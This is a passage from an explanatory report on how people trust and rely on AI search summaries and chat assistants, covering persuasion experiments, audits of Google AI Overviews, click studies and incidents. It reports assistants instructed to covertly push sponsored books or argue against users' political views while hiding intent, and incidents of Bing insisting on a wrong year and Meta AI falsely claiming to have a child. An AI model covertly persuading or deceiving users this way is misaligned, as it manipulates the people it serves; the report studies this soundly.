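Kim and colleagues asked people not to do their own searches, but Yazan and colleagues let participants use any source in their experiment with warm and neutral chatbots. Each page showed a question, the chatbot's answer with links, and a button that opened Google's results. Participants earned a small bonus for correct answers, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

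Being able to search didn't eliminate over-reliance or under-reliance. People who trusted chatbots more in general agreed more with this one, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. The researchers measured general trust after participants had answered the questions, so their experience with this chatbot may have affected how much trust they reported.

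Checking seemed to be mostly habit. 82 people visited at least one ordinary website on every question, 63 never visited one, and the other 54 did so on only some questions. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked, so its mistakes apparently didn't look suspicious enough to prompt a search.

Visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict better accuracy either. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which sources disagree or are easy to misread. One question was which non-primate animals first showed they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many pages name Asian elephants, from a better-known 2006 study. So a careful person could check the chatbot's wrong answer and find a website that supported it.

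People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of these sources, so the advantage may come from the sort of people who consult them. The sample was also unusual, because many people left the study when they learned they had to install the extension.

People agreed more often with the warm chatbot's wrong answers, but this didn't significantly reduce their accuracy. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth may therefore have changed which mistakes people made more than how many they made.

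Only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. People checked by searching again, which is a sensible way to test a claim but a poor way to find out whether the assistant got a sentence from its sources, because that requires opening them. Someone could check every fact in the tram reply this way and never discover that "I'd skip it" appears on none of the cited pages.

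### Opinions have no answer key

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) lists subjective and partly correct answers among the things that complicate research on over-reliance. Measurements can show which SUV has more cargo space for its length, but not whether a tram ride is worth taking. If a visitor skips the ride on the assistant's advice, a researcher can't count that as accepting a wrong answer.

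Well-calibrated users credit an opinion to the assistant and weigh it as a judgment. Researchers can check whether users credit it correctly, at least in an experiment where they know what the cited pages say, but it is harder to determine how much weight users should give it. Suppose visitors rate their interest in riding the tram at 70 out of 100 on average. One randomly chosen group then reads "I'd skip it" with a clear statement that this is the assistant's own view, and its average falls to 62. Another group reads the same words without the statement, in a paragraph that ends with a link badge, and its average falls to 50.

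The 12-point difference shows that the advice has more influence when its origin is unclear, but not that 62 is the correct level of interest. Someone who has enjoyed the assistant's past recommendations could reasonably give its opinion a lot of weight, while someone who loves old trams could ignore it. A researcher could send randomly chosen visitors on the tram and ask whether they were glad they went, but this would only show whether the advice suited most people.

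The safeguards that worked for facts might do less for opinions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 45 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when its sources contradicted it. A fare page doesn't contradict "I'd skip it", because it doesn't cover whether the ride is worth taking, so a reader who finds no conflict may see no reason for doubt. Colours based on a model's probabilities have a similar problem. A model may be almost certain to write "skip", but that probability doesn't measure how much a particular visitor would enjoy the ride.

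Assistants often give reasons for their opinions, and some of those reasons can be checked against facts. If the assistant says "I'd skip it, because the queue takes two hours" and the queue actually takes twenty minutes, a visitor who stays away to avoid a long wait has relied on a wrong answer. An experiment could measure how much users over-rely on the claim about the queue, then correct that claim and measure how much the recommendation still influences them.

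## Experiments on whether slanted answers change opinions

Researchers can't mark an opinion like "I'd skip the tram" right or wrong, but they can slant what people read and see whether their opinions change. A visitor who decides against the tram after reading an assistant's advice may have found its reasons convincing, or may have read it first and looked no further. The visitor may also have believed the advice partly because a search engine showed it, an effect called borrowed authority. In most experiments with slanted answers, opinions change, but researchers can't tell how much of the change is due to the search setting.

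### Favourable pages at the top

Some of the best-known experiments used ordinary search results. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five of them in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reprinted them in *America's Digital Shield* as part of testimony to the US Senate.

In four of the experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be Australia's prime minister in 2010. Participants read short biographies and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on an imitation search engine called Kadoodle and voted again. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but one group saw pages favouring Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw a balanced order. The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 election, with three candidates and no control group.

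The main measure was "vote manipulation power". Epstein and Robertson counted how many people chose the candidate whom their results favoured, before searching (*x*) and afterwards (*x′*), and calculated:

*vote manipulation power = (x′ − x) / x*

In the first experiment, 68 people got slanted results. Before searching, 31 of them chose the candidate their results would favour, and afterwards 46 did. The net gain of 15 people was 48.4% of the original 31, a figure called the vote manipulation power, but only 22.1% of all 68. The table gives both percentages for each experiment.

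| Experiment | Participants | Vote manipulation power | Net gain, as a share of people with slanted results | Showed no awareness of the slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 102 | 48.4% | 22.1% | 75% |
| San Diego, second | 102 | 63.3% | 27.9% | 85% |
| San Diego, third | 102 | 36.7% | 16.2% | 100% |
| US, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 91.4% |
| India | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6% | 99.5% |

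From the second experiment on, the researchers disguised the slant in the San Diego and online versions by moving one page that favoured the other candidate up to third or fourth place. The last column probably overstates how many people missed the slant, because the researchers asked participants only whether anything about the rankings had bothered them.

In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objected that vote manipulation power adds up the gains of rival candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. With three candidates, the measure can exceed 100%. Zweig thought the clearest figure for India was the share of all voters whose preference changed, which was between 2% and 4% depending on the candidate.

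Epstein and Robertson write in their summary that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by "20% or more". Zweig traced the 20% to the results from India, where the figure rose from 10.6% to 19.8% once the researchers left out 56 people who had turned against the favoured candidate. An often-quoted figure of 80% comes from moderate Republicans, one of many subgroups in the US online experiment. Anyone who looks at enough small groups will find a large effect in one of them by chance.

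Zweig also pointed out that the control group moved towards Gillard, a shift that vote manipulation power doesn't account for. The effect remains after correcting for this. In the online experiment, which had 700 people in each group, Gillard gained 44 votes with the balanced order, gained 172 when the order favoured her, and lost 88 when it favoured Abbott. Compared with the balanced order, the order favouring Gillard therefore raised her share of the vote by about 18 percentage points, and the order favouring Abbott raised his by about 19.

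The effect was much smaller in India, where people knew the candidates well. In the online experiment, vote manipulation power was also lower among people who knew more about the candidates (19.3%) than among those who knew little (38.7%). A tourist asking about an unfamiliar tram is more like an American choosing between two Australian candidates than an Indian voter in the middle of an election.

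### Why a high rank persuades

All participants could open the same pages, but they mostly read the ones ranked near the top. People shown different rankings therefore read different arguments, and those arguments alone could have changed their votes.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to separate the effect of the order of search results from the effect of their content. They gave people without strong opinions ten results on a debated topic, such as whether zoos should exist. Half supported the claim and half opposed it, and only the order varied. Most people changed their attitudes after looking at the results, but the order made no detectable difference. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the view taken by most of the pages they read. A slanted ranking may therefore work mainly by changing what people read.

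Epstein gives more weight to trust. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, argues that people learn to believe high-ranking results because most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the correct answer reliably comes first. On this account, people then bring the same trust to questions of opinion, such as "What is the best guitar brand?"

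Epstein describes a test of this idea in which researchers put the answers to simple factual questions at random positions in the search results, so people could no longer count on finding them at the top. Slanted political results then had less influence. This is unusually direct evidence for borrowed authority, because the researchers changed people's experience of the search engine without changing the case for either candidate. But people who had learned to look further down the list may also have read more pages that favoured the other side.

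### One answer above the list

Answer boxes, such as Google's featured snippets, resemble a search assistant's replies more than a ranked list does. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested answer boxes and a voice assistant in three experiments with 1,736 Americans. They again used Australian elections and the same before-and-after measure of votes. They explain that a vote manipulation power of 39% means about 19.5 out of 100 evenly divided voters change sides.

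In the first experiment, 421 people saw slanted results, and about half of them also saw a box that favoured the same candidate. Vote manipulation power was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the box clicked an average of 3.35 results, compared with 4.25 for those who didn't.

The second experiment put a slanted box above balanced results. Vote manipulation power was 38.6% among the 119 people who saw a box, while the votes of the 58 who saw only the balanced results didn't change significantly.

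These boxes looked a lot like the tram reply. One began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", followed by short quotations and a link to the web page they came from. The verdict was outside the quotation marks, so a reader might have thought it came from the linked page or from the search engine, and Epstein and colleagues didn't ask readers which they thought.

The box contained very little information. People's votes moved significantly towards the favoured candidate, but their ratings of how likeable and trustworthy the candidates were did not. This suggests that they followed the verdict without being persuaded by an argument. But they had no stake in the election and had to choose someone, so a small hint may have been enough. They would be less likely to defer on a question they cared about.

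Noticing the slant had opposite effects in the two experiments. When the results below the box were balanced, people who reported bias were less likely to follow the box (a vote manipulation power of 12.5%, compared with 44.4% for everyone else). When the results were slanted, they were more likely to follow it (76.9%, compared with 40.7%). Epstein and colleagues think people trust the order of results so much that they take even a visible slant as a sign of quality. The people who noticed the slant may also have read more of the pages, and so more of the arguments for one side.

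In the third experiment, 1,138 people asked questions of an imitation voice assistant called Dyslexa. Vote manipulation power was 43.8% after one slanted answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. It fell to 50.0% when one of the six answers favoured the other candidate.

Dyslexa told some people that, according to media reports, Scott Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States while Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and it gave others the same answer with the names swapped. An American who wanted closer ties with Australia therefore had good reason to choose whichever man the assistant said wanted them too. No group read the same claims in a newspaper or on a plain page, so the experiment doesn't show whether hearing the claims from the assistant made them more persuasive.

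Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, came closer to testing prominence by itself. Their 182 participants had no strong opinion on their assigned topic, which was school uniforms, intellectual property or whether obesity is a disease. Everyone with the same topic got the same ten results, with both sides equally represented. The study varied only which result came first, in a highlighted box, and the order of the next three.

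People tended to move towards the position in the box. They also adopted its kind of reasoning, such as arguing from what works or from what is fair. The box may therefore have persuaded people by drawing their attention to one argument out of several. An assistant that gives a reason for its opinion could have the same influence, even on readers who don't trust search engines more than other sources.

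### AI summaries for and against raw milk

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran a similar test with AI summaries. In April 2025, they recruited 2,004 American adults and showed each an imitation results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral.

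A control group saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a summary of about 100 words under the heading "AI Overview", either at the top of the page or in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the headlines and extracts on the page, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Participants then reported their attitude to the product or practice, their own intentions and their views on policy. The table shows how many points on a six-point scale their answers moved towards the summary's side.

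| Comparison | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, summary instead of none | 0.375 | 0.398 |
| Intentions, summary instead of none | 0.146 (could be chance) | 0.347 |
| Policy views, summary instead of none | 0.063 (could be chance) | 0.340 |
| Attitude, top of page instead of middle | 0.145 (could be chance) | 0.255 |

Attitudes shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary, and the shifts were similar for both kinds of summary. Moving the summary from the middle to the top had a smaller effect on attitudes and no detectable effect on intentions or policy views.

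Comparing a summary at the top with one in the middle isolates the effect of position, because the wording stays the same. Comparing a page that has a summary with one that doesn't changes much more than position. Xu and colleagues point out that the summaries added no information to the page, but they did repeat one side's case in a form that was easy to take in. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, so those who read the summary may have had less time for the results that contradicted it.

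The experiment had no group that read the same 100 words in a stand-alone chat, so it can't measure how much authority the words gained from appearing on a results page. It also had no group that saw them on that page without the AI heading, so it can't isolate the heading's effect.

People who trusted AI more in general tended to move further towards the summary, although this didn't hold for every outcome. We would expect this if the source of the summary mattered. But Xu and colleagues asked about trust after people had seen the page, and people who trust AI may differ from others in many ways.

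Misattribution can't explain these findings, because the summary's statements did come from the listed search results. The summary was slanted because it left out the other side. A reader who checked every sentence against the search results would have found support for each one and might still have come away with a lopsided view. This makes a one-sided synthesis harder to catch than an opinion like "I'd skip it", which a reader wouldn't find in the cited pages.

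The participants couldn't click the results or choose their own question. In real searches, people's existing views influence what they ask. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a language model with its own opinions can reinforce users' views and make their bias worse. An experiment that measures only movement towards one side could miss this, because people on both sides might become more certain while the average stays the same.

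### An assistant with a book to sell

Opinions about what to buy are closer to the tram advice than opinions about fluoride are. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a Kindle book to receive after the study. They had randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

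Some participants used a search engine that moved sponsored books towards the top. Others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the assistant showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In three others, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
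|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, assistant argues for sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. The detection score is the average of these. Most people scored zero because they noticed no bias. When the assistant argued openly without a label, only 22.3% reported bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. When it hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored.

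The 4.4-point difference between search and neutral chat could be due to chance, so the chat window alone apparently added little. The assistant's arguments added another 34.4 points. Salvi and colleagues tested those arguments only in chat, so the setting could still matter. The same arguments might have been more persuasive on a search page, perhaps in an AI summary above the results.

Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, but the difference could be due to chance. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Even with the warning, more than half of the participants chose a book that the assistant was promoting. Telling readers where a recommendation comes from may therefore correct their beliefs about its source without reducing its influence much. However, a "Sponsored" label discloses a commercial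 motive, and a label stating that no web page supports the advice might work differently.

It is hard to tell how much people cared about their choice. They could exchange the book for a dollar, and between 61% and 70% did. The share who kept the book didn't differ detectably between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 points in the groups the assistant had tried to persuade and by 1.2 points in the search group. The assistant changed which book people picked, but it may have less influence on a decision that takes up a day of their holiday.

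Labels didn't weaken political messages either. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policies moved views by almost 10 points, whether a label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels. Li and Aral's AI label likewise had little or no effect on trust. The arguments seem to account for most of the persuasion, but the labels changed only the supposed author, not where people read the messages.

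### Eight weeks of quiet argument

All of these experiments showed people a slanted answer and measured its effect immediately. In everyday use, people may seldom see slanted answers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant to find out how much influence it would have. It could search the web, and it linked cited claims to their sources.

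The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting to know the assistant by using it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation. The other two groups used the normal version. At the end, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

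Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert argument changed the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

Lack of exposure was part of the reason. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

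But the covert arguments also had little effect on the people who received them. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among those the assistant had argued with, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert conversations had a median of 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in the open ones. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets gives people much less to think about than a discussion of the policy.

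Timing also differed, because people answered the questions right after the open conversation but often long after a covert remark. Among those who had given the assistant an opening for such a remark in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, which is larger than the overall figure but less than a third of the effect of the open conversation. This comparison is only suggestive, since people's own behaviour determined who was in this group.

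More exposure didn't seem to shift opinions further. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but their views didn't change more. Epstein and Robertson had speculated that repeated exposure to slanted results would increase the shift, and *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, from the same line of research, argues that it does. The findings may differ because the kind of exposure did. In the voice assistant experiment, every slanted answer was about the choice people had to make, while the remarks about basic income were asides.

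The result for basic income therefore may not apply to someone who asks an assistant for its opinion. A smaller test on the same platform more closely resembles the tram question. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the covert arguments, even though people had been using the assistant for only a few weeks.

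None of these comparisons isolates the search setting. Both versions of the familiar assistant could search the web, and the open conversation took place with a separate chatbot inside a survey. That chatbot was far more persuasive even though people hadn't spent weeks getting used to it, so a long, direct argument evidently mattered more than familiarity. People who already trusted the platform changed their opinions somewhat more in response to the covert arguments (0.060 compared with 0.021 standard deviations), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

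Users partly noticed the covert arguments. On a five-point scale, they rated the assistant 0.13 points higher than other participants did on trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher on seeming biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed their suspicion.

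## What audits, click records and surveys show

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the answers that people saw. Other researchers have studied real products by comparing Google's summaries with the pages they cite, recording what people clicked, or asking people where they thought the answers came from. Their work covers far more searches than the experiments, but most of it doesn't separate facts from opinions.

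### Checking Google's summaries against their sources

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, including 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches. Longer searches were also more likely to get one, even when they weren't questions.

The searches came from Google Trends, which lists currently popular topics, so roughly half were about sports. Only 265 were about travel, and 23 of those got a summary, so the audit provides little evidence about travel advice. The researchers also counted a search as a question only if it began with one of 15 words, and "should" wasn't on the list. "Should I take the tram" would therefore have counted as a non-question, although it asks for an opinion.

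Summaries were less common than average for searches about politics (7.5%) and about law and government (9.6%). This may be because Google says it limits summaries on sensitive topics, though sports and travel had similarly low rates, and health, also a sensitive topic, had a much higher one (26.6%).

The researchers used a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, to check the summaries. The model first split each summary into separate factual claims. One short summary about American football's 2026 player draft became 13 claims about its dates, venues and broadcasters. The model then gave each claim one of five labels, using the text of the cited pages.

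| Label | What the cited pages contained | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support for the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less exact terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Information that contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No mention of the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers call unsupported. For example, one summary stated that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticket website. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, though the claim could still be true.

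Two people checked 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 98. Even so, the true rate is probably below 11.0%. The model had no access to pages on YouTube or social media, and most of the claims it labelled incorrect or omitted came from summaries that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages also changed before the researchers saved them, so a correct forecast could look unsupported.

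In another respect the audit was lenient, because the model compared each claim with all the pages the summary cited. A claim could pass even if the link beside it led to the wrong page. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes an audit that compared statements in 3,474 medical summaries with the pages cited for them. An automated checker found support for 47.1% of the statements it could score. The researchers adjusted this to 56.7% because the checker was stricter than human reviewers.

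In the audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, by contrast, 94.8% of health claims had support. Matching each statement to its own links may explain part of this gap. Splitting sentences into simple claims probably raised the figure too, because a long statement can fail when only one part lacks support. The two audits also used different searches and checkers.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the quality of the websites cited in summaries had little to do with whether the claims matched them, so a link to a reputable website doesn't guarantee that it supports the claim. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited websites averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the results on the first page, although the top three results scored slightly higher than the cited websites. Nearly 30% of the cited websites didn't appear on the first page of results, so a reader who scrolls down to find a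 summary's source often won't see it there.

### Unsupported claims and opinions

The 11.0% doesn't include opinions. The researchers wanted only statements that someone could check, so they told the model to leave opinions, value judgments, advice and recommendations out of its list of claims. In the tram reply, the model would list the fare and leave out "I'd skip it". It would list "A travel columnist advises skipping the ride", because the cited pages can show whether a columnist gave that advice.

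Leaving out opinions makes sense in a test of accuracy, but it means a summary could get a perfect score with ten well-supported facts and a recommendation that isn't on any page. In this audit, 41.9% of the summaries had support for every claim, and any of those could also have contained the assistant's own advice.

The medical audit kept more kinds of sentence. It classed 20.8% of statements as facts without a citation and another 17.8% as headings or conversational text. The second group could include an assistant's opinions, but it also covers headings such as "Symptoms", so it isn't a count of opinions either.

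To count opinions, researchers would have to keep the sentences these audits set aside and check whether the cited pages make the same judgments. This would take a lot of reading, because the median summary in the audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cited eight pages, and the median travel summary cited twelve. The result for AI Overviews might not apply to AI Mode or ChatGPT, where follow-up questions give the assistant more chances to offer advice.

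### Clicks when a summary appears

Users rarely open the pages that a summary cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

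The 1% is approximate. Pew knew which web addresses people had visited but not what Google had shown them, so it had the searches repeated in April and matched the addresses to the new results. Google's summaries change a lot from day to day. In Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's audit, when the same trending search came up on different days, Google was consistent about whether to show a summary 96% of the time, but two summaries cited exactly the same pages in only 0.24% of cases. Summaries for less newsworthy searches probably change more slowly, but Pew could still have missed clicks on links that had disappeared by April. It could also have overcounted, because it credited the summary with clicks on any link that appeared both there and in the ordinary results.

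Pew's comparison also mixes different kinds of search. Summaries appear more often for questions and long searches, and people might click less after those searches anyway.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by hiding summaries from randomly chosen people. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks. One group used Google as usual. For a second group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. For a third, it sent every search to AI Mode. Google produced summaries for about 42% of searches in the first two groups, far more than in the audit of trending topics.

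| Searches | What people saw | Clicks to other websites per search | Searches with no such click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that trigger a summary | Summary shown | 0.38 | 72% |
| Only those that trigger a summary | Summary hidden | 0.61 | 54% |
| All | Google as usual | 0.52 | 60% |
| All | Summaries hidden | 0.64 | 50% |
| All | AI Mode | 0.36 | 70% |

Summaries reduced clicks by about 38% on searches where they appeared. The first two groups clicked about equally often when a search didn't trigger a summary, as we would expect if the summaries caused the difference. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and reported that links inside summaries received about 8% of all clicks.

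The AI Mode results are less reliable because many people in that group removed the extension or found a way around it, and because a whole conversation counted as one search. But *Studie* (Dobler, 2026) describes a similar result from another field trial, in which people who used only AI Mode for a week clicked on websites 18.8 percentage points less often.

### What a missing click can mean

Click records can look the same whether a reply met the user's need, won misplaced trust or wasn't trusted at all. Suppose three people read the tram reply and close the browser. The first wanted to know the fare and now does. The second mistakenly thinks that a reviewer wrote "I'd skip it" and cancels the trip. The third doesn't believe the reply and gives up.

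*AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, the Indian School of Business's account of Agarwal and Sen's experiment, attributes the drop in clicks to users being content with Google's answers. The experiment's final survey partly supports this. People with and without summaries gave almost identical ratings, about 4 out of 5, for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easy it was to find. Summaries may therefore have met people's needs equally well with fewer clicks.

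But people can be satisfied with a wrong answer. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, the people an AI search tool misled about SUVs still rated its results as reliable. People can also click less without being satisfied. The AI Mode group clicked least, but its average ratings on the same three questions were only about 3 out of 5.

Agarwal and Sen's data weakly suggest that trust affects how often people click. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5. When summaries were visible, people who answered 4 or 5 clicked about 0.10 fewer times per search than less trusting people. When the extension hid the summaries, the gap was only about 0.02. Trusting people may accept a summary without looking further, but the change in the gap could be chance. A clearer pattern appeared among people who felt comfortable with AI tools, and they may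 simply be better at getting what they need from a summary.

People can also check an answer without clicking the links beside it. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment usually ran a new search instead, which Pew would class as continuing to search Google. If summaries led to much checking of this kind, people who saw them should have searched more. Agarwal and Sen found no clear difference in the number of searches, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

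Many searches ended without a click before AI summaries existed. According to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*, earlier studies put the share at 49% in 2019 and about 65% in 2020, though they used different data, so the numbers don't give a reliable trend. Not clicking is sometimes harmless, as when someone only wants to confirm the time in Tokyo.

More than 95% of people in Agarwal and Sen's first two groups either noticed no change to Google during the two weeks or weren't sure. People who don't notice that the summaries are gone may also not remember whether something they read came from a summary or a website. The researchers didn't test this, and click records can't show it.

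### Where users thought a chat's answers came from

In March 2023, for *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, Capra and Arguello watched ten students use a page with Bing search results on the left and a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the right. The students researched osmosis, the five best measures for choosing a stock, and the causes of income disparity in the United States. They thought aloud as they worked, and an interviewer later asked whether they had an idea where the chat's information came from.

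The system sent the model only the conversation, not the search results, so the model answered from what it had learned in training. Yet at least four of the ten students thought the replies came from web results or suspected a connection. One assumed the chat used the same sort of pages as the search engine, "just sort of summarized". Another thought some of the chat's investing suggestions "literally came from listicles" in the search results. Others had no idea where the replies came from.

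This is misattribution in a working search tool, and the investing example involves judgment, because the students had asked which measures were best. The mistake was understandable, because the system sent every web search to the chat as well and showed the results and the reply side by side. Some phrases in the reply were also links that started new web searches. The model may have learned from similar listicles in training, so its suggestions could match the search results without coming from them.

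Of the four students who believed that the chat summarised web pages, one said they didn't trust it and another trusted it less than the search engine. The student who didn't trust it still pasted its replies into their notes when they were running out of time. Students who did trust the chat often said that its answers sounded reasonable or matched what they already knew. That is a weak test for an opinion, because "I'd skip it" sounds reasonable whether or not any reviewer wrote it.

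The study covered only ten students, and one researcher analysed the interviews in less than a week, so it can't show how common the mistake is. Search assistants now retrieve web pages, so the students' assumption would be right about some sentences and wrong about others. Many of the students complained that the chat didn't link to its sources. Current products provide links, which may make it even more natural to assume that the whole reply came from the web.

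Citation Labs, a marketing company, ran a think-aloud study of shopping in Google's AI Mode. Participants had to recommend products such as televisions and washing machines to a friend or relative. When they asked in ordinary language, AI Mode gave them a complete list of recommendations, which they accepted. They were relying on something close to an opinion, but the recommendations could have come from review websites, so accepting them doesn't necessarily mean that participants mistook an opinion for search results.

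### What survey answers about trust cover

The survey report *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) finds that 77% of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Another, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026), finds that 70% use search engines for news at least sometimes, often to verify a story or learn more about it. At least 47% of adults must therefore belong to both groups. People who use a search engine to check a claim are looking for evidence, and they may treat an assistant's judgment as part of it.

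Whether a survey can show that users treat a chat persona's opinions as search results depends on the wording of its questions. Agarwal and Sen asked about trust in "AI-generated information". The average was about 3.4 out of 5 before the experiment, and two weeks with or without summaries made no meaningful difference. But someone who trusts an assistant completely on fares and not at all on whether a tram is worth riding might answer 3, as might someone with moderate trust in both, and the survey can't distinguish them.

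*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. Many users therefore know that chatbots get facts wrong. But people can only report the mistakes they notice. The question also doesn't cover advice, and someone who double-checks a chatbot's facts might still follow its recommendations.

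News publishers have a stake in how people answer questions about sources. Reeves (2026) argues in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, in the trade publication Press Gazette, that people's trust in AI answers depends on the news organisations they cite. If so, a respected newspaper's name could make readers trust the whole answer more, including an opinion the newspaper never published. But Anderl and colleagues, who compared an encyclopedia page with conversational systems, found that people's stated trust doesn't always match how they judge a particular answer.

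Surveys can also miss people who don't realise they are reading AI text. The survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covered nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that an average of 24% of respondents said they had seen a label for AI-made content in the past week, while 20% said they had seen an AI news summary in bullet points. People who took such a summary for a journalist's work would probably have said they hadn't seen one. They are also the most likely to think a person wrote any opinion in it.

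## Incidents and court rulings

Surveys rarely show how someone interpreted a particular reply. News reports and court files sometimes do, but they are a skewed sample, because an answer usually makes the news only after someone notices a problem with it. A visitor who mistook a chat persona's "I'd skip it" for a reviewer's advice would have no reason to report it.

### Answers that gave themselves away

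In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent about two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which was part of the search engine and could summarise web pages. When Roose moved on to personal subjects, the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. Roose didn't mistake any of this for search results. He wrote that he knew the chatbot wasn't sentient, but the conversation disturbed him enough that he had trouble sleeping. Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five turns.

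Another exchange that month began more like an ordinary search. A user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, and Bing replied that it wasn't out yet because the year was still 2022. When the user objected, Bing insisted it was right and complained about the user's behaviour. Anyone would have noticed the wrong year, but people can't check most search answers from memory.

Meta AI's best-known error happened outside search. In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group for Manhattan mothers asked about school programmes for children who are both gifted and disabled. Meta AI replied that it had such a child in a New York City programme and praised a particular school. When group members confronted it, it apologised and wrote that it was a language model with no experiences or children, according to screenshots seen by the Associated Press.

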